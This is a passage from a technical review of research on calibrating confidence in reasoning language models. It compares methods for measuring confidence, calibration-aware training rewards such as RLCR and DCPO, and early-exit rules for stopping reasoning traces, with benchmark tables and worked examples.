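- **Prefix-conditioned resampling** goes back to the text before a step and samples ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small language model judges whether each is consistent with the original step, and the share that is consistent becomes the confidence. To limit the compute, they did this for at most 20 steps per trace.

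Each measure is flawed for this purpose. The first two depend on how predictable the text is, and a model can be almost certain that its next word will be "maybe". The rescaled DeepConf score can't fall below $(\ln 5)/8$, or about 0.20, so a step that sounds very doubtful can never match it exactly. The score also depends on the divisor, since dividing by 10 instead of 8 would turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.64 and change the faithfulness of every such step. Resampling measures whether the model would make a similar move again, which it may well do even when the move is wrong.

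### Three estimates of the same traces

The table shows averages for QwQ-32B on 756 to 1,000 questions per benchmark. LegalBench tests legal reasoning, MuSR contains questions about short stories that take several steps of inference to answer, and HLE is a set of expert questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Decisiveness of the wording | Recurrent chain | DeepConf | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
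| AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| LegalBench | 0.823 | 0.624 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.809 |
| MuSR | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.736 | 0.665 | 0.806 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.859 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| HLE | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

Each of the three estimators ranks the benchmarks in a different order. The recurrent chain assigns QwQ higher confidence on HLE, where it is right 11% of the time, than on LegalBench, where it is right 82% of the time. Resampling can also mislead. On a MuSR question about where a character would look for a logbook that someone else had moved, QwQ answered wrongly in three short steps that it reproduced every time, for a confidence of 1.0. DeepSeek-8B answered the same question correctly after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

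Gani and colleagues summarise faithfulness by averaging it evenly over the range of confidence that a model uses. For the two models, the benchmark averages ranged from 0.66 with resampling to 0.78 with DeepConf, which they call moderate. These scores sound better than they are, because unrelated numbers can score as high. Two unrelated numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so they would score 0.67. Two drawn evenly between 0.4 and 1 would score 0.80.

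Rank correlations avoid this problem. Across steps, the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for the recurrent chain and 0.16 for resampling. Over whole traces it was 0.63 for DeepConf and 0.10 for resampling. The wording therefore tracks internal confidence, but mainly as measured by DeepConf, the measure closest to the wording itself. A sentence that weighs possibilities can continue in more ways than an equation can, which by itself would lower both its decisiveness and its DeepConf score.

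When the models' wording did not match their confidence, it was more often too hesitant than too decisive. Confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases with the recurrent chain and fell below it in 27%. With DeepConf the shares were 54% and 31%, and with resampling they were about equal.

Some of this surplus doubt seems to come from fine-tuning on another model's traces. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on long traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of the model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after fine-tuning, while its internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 with the recurrent chain and from 0.74 to 0.79 with DeepConf. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its recurrent confidence barely changed and its DeepConf score fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The models had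 learned to write like a hesitant reasoner, but most of that hesitation did not show up in either confidence measure. The reverse also occurs, as Braun and colleagues' results on Gemma 4 showed.

### Prompting for doubt

Gani and colleagues tried to use prompts to improve the match. In one, they told the model to express its confidence based only on its own perception. In a stronger version, they added a system prompt saying that the model is precisely aware of its internal uncertainty, and they listed phrases with their probabilities, such as "highly likely" for 0.87. They cite earlier work in which such prompts made models without reasoning training more faithful.

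The stronger prompt changed faithfulness by between −0.033 and +0.015 across two models, five benchmarks and three estimators. For QwQ, this is probably because the prompt barely changed its wording, as the average decisiveness of its traces moved by at most 0.017 on any benchmark. DeepSeek-8B's wording changed more, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, but its wording matched its confidence no better than before.

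When Nyandwi and colleagues told the thinking version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of MATH-500 traces that expressed uncertainty rose from 55.0% to 97.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The prompt also changed other things about the traces, so the loss may not come from the doubt alone. With this prompt, expressed doubt no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because nearly every trace contains it.

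## How training for reasoning changes confidence

Telling a model to express doubt did little to make its doubt informative. The usual reward for reasoning does not depend on the model's confidence, so several research teams have changed the training instead.

### Guessing under a correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer the model has worked out, and gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right therefore earns more reward on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it gets no penalty for claiming 99%.

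Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR also causes overconfidence directly. They claim that the reward is highest only when the model puts all its probability on a single correct trace. However, their proof shows that any spread of probability over correct traces earns the same reward, so RLVR allows a model's traces to become less varied, as they often do, but doesn't require it.

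### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, right or wrong, into a penalty. The rule is proper if the average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability of being right. The Brier score is one example. Its penalty is $(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $q^2$ for a wrong one, so a model that is right with probability $p$ has an average penalty of

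$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. The table shows the average penalty for a model that is right 60% of the time, next to the absolute error $|q-z|$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
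| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected Brier penalty is lowest when it reports a confidence of 0.6. Its expected absolute error is lowest when it reports 1.0, so absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, and a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

A reward made only of the Brier penalty has a loophole. A model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any penalty. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of Damani and colleagues, closes it by adding the usual reward for correctness:

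$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

When the model's stated confidence equals its probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. An answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average, one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.64, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

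Some proper scoring rules, when added to a reward for correctness, can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than a real attempt. The logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by $-\ln q$ and a wrong one by $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Under this rule, an answer that is right 60% of the time and given with 60% confidence would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works only if the scoring rule limits how much more it can penalize a right answer than a wrong one at the same confidence, and the logarithmic score has no such limit.

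### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, using mathematics problems. They measured overconfidence with the positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr).$$

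Confidence in this paper was calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the response. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text gives these figures for AIME 2024, but in its detailed results they are averages over five benchmarks, and the AIME 2024 figures are 0.431 and 0.505.

The published numbers are hard to reconcile. PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't exceed ECE on the same bins. But the reported ECE after training was 0.248, which is lower than the PCE and down from 0.311 before training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to 0.98, but average accuracy rose about as much, from 49.0% to 60.4%, so the gap between them barely changed.

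The effect on ranking is easier to interpret. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for the token-based score and from 0.609 to 0.532 for the model's stated confidence.

Testing a model outside its training domain also helps separate confidence from accuracy, because training changes accuracy less there. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*), Lee and Lee (2026, *RL-ARC*), and Damani and colleagues ran such tests. All values below are for stated confidence, before and after RLVR.

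| Model and training questions | ECE, training domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.54 → 0.40 | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
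| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Wang, Luo and colleagues) | 0.34 → 0.32 | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

In the training domain, ECE fell every time, mostly because the models got more answers right. In other domains, ECE rose and AUROC fell every time. In the first row, accuracy outside the training domain barely changed, so the higher ECE means the model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

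These results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models rank their answers better than models without thinking. One difference is trace length. The RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA averaged only 92 tokens per response, too few to explore alternatives. But trace length may not fully explain the conflict, because ranking also got worse in Qwen3-8B and the distilled Llama model, which had earlier training on long traces.

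### Three kinds of training from one model

RLVR is one of several ways to train a model to reason. Li, Du and colleagues compared three, starting each time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using the same mathematics problems:

- In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model learned to imitate traces from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer.
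- In **reinforcement learning**, the model received the usual RLVR reward for correct answers.
- In **on-policy distillation**, the model wrote its own traces and learned to match the larger model's next-token probabilities at each position.

They used DeepConf's token confidence for three decisions. Before the trace, they used its value at the first token to predict whether a majority vote would solve the question. During the trace, they stopped and discarded traces whose confidence fell below a threshold. After the trace, they counted votes only from the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence. The last column of the table uses PosConf, a variant of this confidence score.

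| Version | Before: AUROC | During: AIME accuracy, using all tokens → 30% | After: plain vote → top 10% → top 10% by PosConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 0.594 | – | 46.2% → 46.4% → – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 17.0% → 25.3% | 59.8% → 54.4% → 54.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 20.2% → 22.3% | 57.4% → 62.8% → 63.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 19.6% → 25.0% | 58.5% → 53.5% → 55.0% |

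Each kind of training did best at a different stage. Confidence before the trace was most useful after distillation, and confidence during the trace helped most after supervised fine-tuning, at least on AIME. On MATH500, the distilled version gained more from early stopping, 6.6 points against 4.6. Confidence after the trace improved the vote only in the version trained with reinforcement learning. (The accuracies in the "during" column are far below those for voting, so they are probably averages over single traces.)

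The reinforcement-learning version's confidence can still carry information about difficulty despite its AUROC of 0.320. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so the score consistently ranked hard questions above easy ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than the distilled version's. Li, Du and colleagues conclude that this model is worse at judging difficulty, but the results fit a score that has changed direction equally well. Either way, a user who kept an existing rule of sending low-confidence questions to a stronger model would send the wrong ones.

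### Where in the trace confidence is informative

Li, Du and colleagues then plotted the average token confidence of correct and incorrect traces against relative position in the trace, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After supervised fine-tuning, correct traces had higher confidence almost throughout, and the gap was larger near the answer. After reinforcement learning, the two curves were nearly the same at first and then separated quickly. After distillation, correct traces started with higher confidence, but incorrect ones overtook them later.

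PosConf averages confidence only over the part of the trace where it is informative. For a trace of $m$ tokens with token confidences $c_t$, the score is

$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}c_t,$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens whose relative position $t/m$ lies in the chosen interval. For scoring finished traces, the method uses the last 40% after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and the first 60% after distillation.

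Suppose a distilled model's correct trace has an average confidence of 16 over its first 60% and 15 over the rest, while its wrong trace averages 15 over the first 60% and 18 over the rest. The wrong trace has the higher average overall, 16.2 against 15.6, even though the correct trace is higher over the first 60%.

In the reinforcement-learning version, PosConf reached its best average accuracy, 63.5%, when only the top 5% of traces voted. The paper highlights the 6.1-point gain over the plain vote, but this result is only 0.7 points above the best result with ordinary confidence (62.8%). About 60% of the 6.1 points comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 44.0%, or about four more correct answers out of 30. In the distilled version, PosConf recovered some of the accuracy lost by filtering but still did worse than the plain vote.

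PosConf also improved early stopping. Because a system can't know a trace's final length in advance, Li, Du and colleagues estimated it from 32 earlier traces for the same question. For the distilled version, they allowed stopping only in the first 60% of the trace, which raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points across the four benchmarks at 30% of the tokens.

They chose the intervals using AIME 2024, which was also one of the test sets, so the results there may be too favourable. The other results came from mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model. They also did not compare these scores with trace length, which matched or beat DeepConf's minimum-based score in Mallappa's tests.

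### RLCR inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on two sets of questions, 20,000 from HotpotQA and 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. The model wrote a trace, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence. They compared RLCR with RLVR alone and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

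| Training questions | Method | Accuracy, training domain | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other domains | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
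| Mathematics | RLVR with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR was much better calibrated than RLVR here, with little loss of accuracy. The second model ranked mathematics answers better within the training domain, but lost more of its advantage in other domains. Even with RLCR, ECE in other domains was 0.21 to 0.25, which is too high to take a stated confidence at face value. The model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 1.

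Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the written analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's effect on accuracy varied widely in other teams' tests. Compared with RLVR, it lowered accuracy in the training domain by 0.6 to 7.4 points in Lee and Lee's tests on three models, and by 3.9 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy was 1.2 points higher with RLCR.

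The reward itself may be one reason for a loss in accuracy. At a stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. A right answer therefore earns 1.8 more than a wrong one at a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 0.2 more at 0.1. Once a model learns to state low confidence on hard questions, the reward gives it less incentive to learn to solve them. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards for each question, which would reduce this effect.

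### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. According to their proof, the fastest way to raise an overconfident model's accuracy works against reducing its calibration error. But they hold accuracy fixed when calculating how to reduce that error, even though higher accuracy also brings an overconfident model closer to calibration. With a squared penalty, including this effect removes the conflict whenever confidence varies less than correctness, as it does in a model that nearly always states 95% confidence. The proof is therefore weak support for their method, but the method can still be tested independently of it.

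DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) gives the two parts of each response separate rewards. The tokens of the trace and answer receive the usual reward for correctness, and only the tokens that state the confidence receive a reward for calibration. The target for the confidence is the average of the share of the eight sampled responses to the question that were right and the result of this response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If five of the eight were right, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one.

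The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones in this example, it does best by always stating 0.81, although it is right only 62.5% of the time. This flaw did not prevent large gains in practice. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
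|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 60.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLVR's accuracy was 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence. DCPO was barely better calibrated than RLCR, so its main advantage was accuracy. A version trained on programming tasks also matched RLVR's accuracy, with an average ECE of 0.175 against 0.287. Ma and colleagues did not test either version outside its training domain, but Wang, Luo and colleagues later did.

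### Confidence values bunched before training

RLCR and DCPO can reward only the confidence values that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidences stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

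This slows learning. If the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $u_i$ is the average reward for doing so, the training signal that makes $c_i$ more or less frequent is

$$\pi_i\Bigl(u_i-\sum_j\pi_j u_j\Bigr).$$

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.4 in the other 1%. The average reward is −0.54 for stating 0.95 and −0.24 for stating 0.4, so the honest value is better. But the training signal towards 0.4 is only 0.003, because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

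Similarly, ECE fell during RLCR training on Qwen3-8B, but AUROC did not improve. Accuracy dropped by 39.1% from MATH500 to the harder MinervaMath, while average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each training question, it samples 50 responses from the model and replaces the confidence in each with the same kind of target as DCPO's. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6, the model's success rate on that question. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT draws an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns the stated confidence from all of these responses, but the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones.

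Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight from other domains, mostly factual and reading questions.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
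| CalibSFT, no reinforcement learning | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

Outside mathematics, DCPO was no better than RLCR. Applying CalibSFT before either method cut its ECE by more than 40% and slightly raised its accuracy. CalibSFT also improved calibration and ranking for the three other reinforcement-learning methods in the study. CalibSFT alone lowered the AUROC outside mathematics from the untrained model's 0.657 to 0.612, so it works best as preparation for a calibration reward. It requires sampling and checking 50 responses for every training question.

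### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

Lee and Lee start from the observation that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. In RL-ARC, the model states two confidences, $c_a$ for the answer and $c_r$ for the reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

$$R=z-(z-c_a)^2-\begin{cases}\lambda_{+}(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right},\\ \lambda_{-}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong},\end{cases}$$

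where $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ set the strength of the penalty. A right answer costs more if the two confidences differ, and a wrong answer costs more if the model trusted its reasoning. No label records whether the reasoning was valid, so $c_r$ depends only on whether the answer was right.

With the added penalty, the reward is also no longer a proper scoring rule. If both $\lambda$ values are 1, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the highest expected reward by stating 0.48 confidence in its answer and 0.29 in its reasoning. The reward therefore favors some underconfidence, which probably helps in unfamiliar domains, where models tend to be overconfident.

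Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on six sets of science, reasoning and factual questions.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
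| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison. Its mathematics accuracy was less than half a point below RLVR's on the two Qwen models, but 2.8 points below on the distilled Llama model. Outside mathematics, its AUROC was the same as RLCR's on two of the three models. In those two cases, the lower ECE may only reflect lower confidence overall, which a user with labelled answers could also get by rescaling RLCR's scores.

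## Stopping a trace early

A system that can score a trace while the model is still writing it can also stop the trace early. It can keep the current answer and save the remaining tokens if there is evidence that more thinking would not change that answer. It can also discard the trace and use the tokens for another attempt, but this requires a different kind of evidence, that the trace is heading for a wrong answer.

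### The general loop

Both uses follow the same loop:

1. Wait for a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break, a word like "wait", or a fixed number of tokens.
2. Compute a score $C_i$ from the question and the prefix.
3. Compare the score with a threshold.
4. Stop, or let the model continue to the next checkpoint.

A stopping rule can end a settled trace at the first checkpoint where $C_i\ge\lambda$, or abandon a bad one at the first checkpoint where $C_i$ falls below some lower limit.

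Checking a trace more often makes it more likely to stop on a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong intermediate answer has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold at any one checkpoint. If the checks were independent, a trace with 50 checkpoints would have a 64% chance of stopping on a wrong answer. Successive scores are usually correlated, so the real figure is lower, but a threshold that is safe for a single check can be far too low for a long trace.

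### Trial answers

DEER, the method of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), asks for an answer whenever the model writes a word such as "wait". It inserts a short prompt for the final answer, lets the model write a trial answer of $l$ tokens, and computes

$$C_i=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{l}p_t\Bigr)^{1/l},$$

where $p_t$ is the highest next-token probability at position $t$ of the trial answer. For three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the score is 0.956. With a threshold of 0.95, DEER would close the thinking there. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the model continues the trace.

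DynaSoR, another early-exit method, needs no probabilities. It asks for an answer at fixed intervals and stops once several consecutive answers agree.

Answer probabilities computed after reasoning are often overconfident. Qwen3 models had this problem with their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to close their thinking on their own after writing the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Exiting whenever the model closed its thinking gave higher accuracy than exiting on the confidence score alone.

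### Exits based on hidden states

Zhang and colleagues used their probe, which predicts whether an intermediate answer is right, to stop a trace at the first answer that scored above a threshold. They tested this on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A threshold of 0.90 saved 19% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and gave 88.2% accuracy, or about two fewer questions answered correctly. At a token count where the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers reached only about 82.5%, so the probe identified good places to stop.

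The rule was applied to traces that the model had already finished and Gemini had divided at the intermediate answers. A live system would have to find those answers as the model writes, and the savings don't include the computation this would take.

Boppana and colleagues avoid this step because their attention probe predicts the answer directly. When its confidence in one of the four options passes a threshold, the model stops and the system returns that option. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, exiting at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, exiting at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract lists token savings of 80% and 30% instead, perhaps for other thresholds. For a model that is right 90% of the time, keeping 97% of the accuracy means losing 2.7 percentage points.

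*SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds the exit signal into speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The draft model also uses the large model's hidden state to predict confidence, progress through the reasoning, and the number of tokens still needed. The system stops the reasoning at a paragraph break if all three pass their thresholds, for example if confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3, and fewer than 200 tokens remain.

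*SpecExit* creates its training labels by closing the thinking after each paragraph of a finished trace and checking whether the model still gives its original answer. It treats everything after the earliest point where the answer matches as redundant. The method therefore learns when an answer has stopped changing, whether or not it is correct.

The method smooths the three signals over time, which helps with the problem of repeated checks. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy was 86.3% with the chosen smoothing, 80.4% without it, and 85.1% with full traces. Smoothing increased token use from 7,074 to 8,469, still below the 10,118 of full traces. The comparison of smoothing methods used the same benchmarks as the main results, so the chosen one may look better than it would on new questions.

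### A settled answer can be wrong

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, test directly whether a model has settled on an answer. They first looked for entries in the late layers of Qwen3 models that push the model to keep writing after it has stated an answer, leaving out entries that also help it complete the answer. When a trace states an answer, the method briefly sets these entries to zero and measures the stop margin,

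$$h=\ell_{\text{stop}}-\max_{v\ne\text{stop}}\ell_v,$$

where $\ell_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ and "stop" is the marker that closes the thinking. A positive margin means that closing is the most likely next step.

Disturbing a model in any way might change this margin, so Qi and Jiang also zero two random sets of entries of the same size. If $h_B$ is the undisturbed margin, $h_T$ the margin with the chosen entries removed, and $h_{R_1}$ and $h_{R_2}$ the margins for the random sets, they compute

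$$c=h_T-\max(h_{R_1},h_{R_2}),\qquad d=\max_i|h_{R_i}-h_B|.$$

On mathematics problems, the method accepts the answer if $c\ge6$ and $d\le0.75$. For example, if the margin is −9.0 undisturbed, −1.0 with the chosen entries removed, and −8.8 and −9.3 with the random ones removed, then $c=7.8$ and $d=0.3$, so the method accepts the answer and the trace ends. If the test fails, the model continues from a saved, undisturbed state.

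The multiple-choice version is stricter. The model must have stated the same option at least twice and written at least 64 more tokens, and the option must stay ahead in two further checks. Qi and Jiang ran it on 2,048 MMLU-Pro traces from Qwen3-1.7B, let each trace also run to its natural end, and compared the two answers. It stopped 190 traces early:

| Answer at the exit | Answer at full length | Traces | Effect of stopping |
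|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 114 | Saves tokens |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Saves tokens and avoids an error |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | Cuts off a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71 | Saves tokens and keeps the error |

Stopping changes accuracy only through the cases in the two middle rows, so here it gained five correct answers. But 37% of the answers it returned were wrong. The test's response predicted correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.502). Qi and Jiang conclude that the test measures whether the decision is stable, and they warn against using it to verify answers.

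Answer stability is the right criterion for saving tokens without losing accuracy. Stopping early does no harm if the model would have ended with the same wrong answer anyway. But an early exit is not evidence that the answer is right, because a stability rule accepts stable errors as readily as correct answers. A system that can send doubtful questions to a person or a stronger model therefore needs a separate score to decide which ones to send.

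The third row covers the more direct danger, and it is empty here partly because the method is so cautious. (Even with no harm in 114 cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence.) Looser rules can cut off corrections. DeepSeek-R1 corrected its answer to the Python question only after the probe's confidence in the wrong option had reached 90%. Exiting at 80%, the threshold Boppana and colleagues used on GPQA Diamond, would have cut off that correction, while exiting at 95% would probably have let the model continue. Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces with a reasoning failure were right far more often if they contained a self-correction, which suggests that such cases matter, especially on hard problems.

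To measure how often early stopping prevents a correction, one has to run a sample of the stopped traces to the end, as Qi and Jiang did. The stopped traces alone are not enough, because the corrections would have come in text the model never wrote.

### The cost of checking

An exit rule must save more than its checks use. If a trace has a check of $k$ tokens after every $m$ tokens and stops at a fraction $f$ of its full length, the share of tokens saved is

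$$1-f\Bigl(1+\frac{k}{m}\Bigr).$$

If a method generates a 20-token trial answer every 100 tokens, stopping a trace at 80% of its length saves only 4% of the tokens, and a trace that never stops early uses 20% more tokens than it would without checks. Qi and Jiang's check takes only 3 to 13 token computations. Counting all checks, their net savings were 2.6% on MATH (with a Qwen3-8B model that they had compressed) and 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. The savings are small because the method waits until the trace already contains the answer and then rejects most opportunities to stop.

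Yang and colleagues measured both tokens and total running time on the same hardware. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It compares DEER with ordinary full traces, and SpecExit with full traces generated by speculative decoding (EAGLE-3), so that the comparisons exclude the speedup from speculative decoding itself.

| Benchmark | DEER: tokens | DEER: time | DEER: accuracy | SpecExit: tokens | SpecExit: time | SpecExit: accuracy |
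|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −32% | +48% | 95.3% → 94.3% | −54% | −46% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| MATH500 | −27% | −2% | 96.6% → 94.4% | −28% | −7% | 96.6% → 96.8% |
| AIME | −9% | −10% | 86.7% → 70.0% | −10% | +10% | 80.0% → 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0% | +55% | 68.7% → 67.2% | −22% | −35% | 67.7% → 68.7% |

On GSM8K, DEER generated about a third fewer tokens but took almost 50% longer. SpecExit's savings were much more useful on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. On AIME, SpecExit took longer despite generating fewer tokens, possibly because the longest traces determine when a batch finishes.

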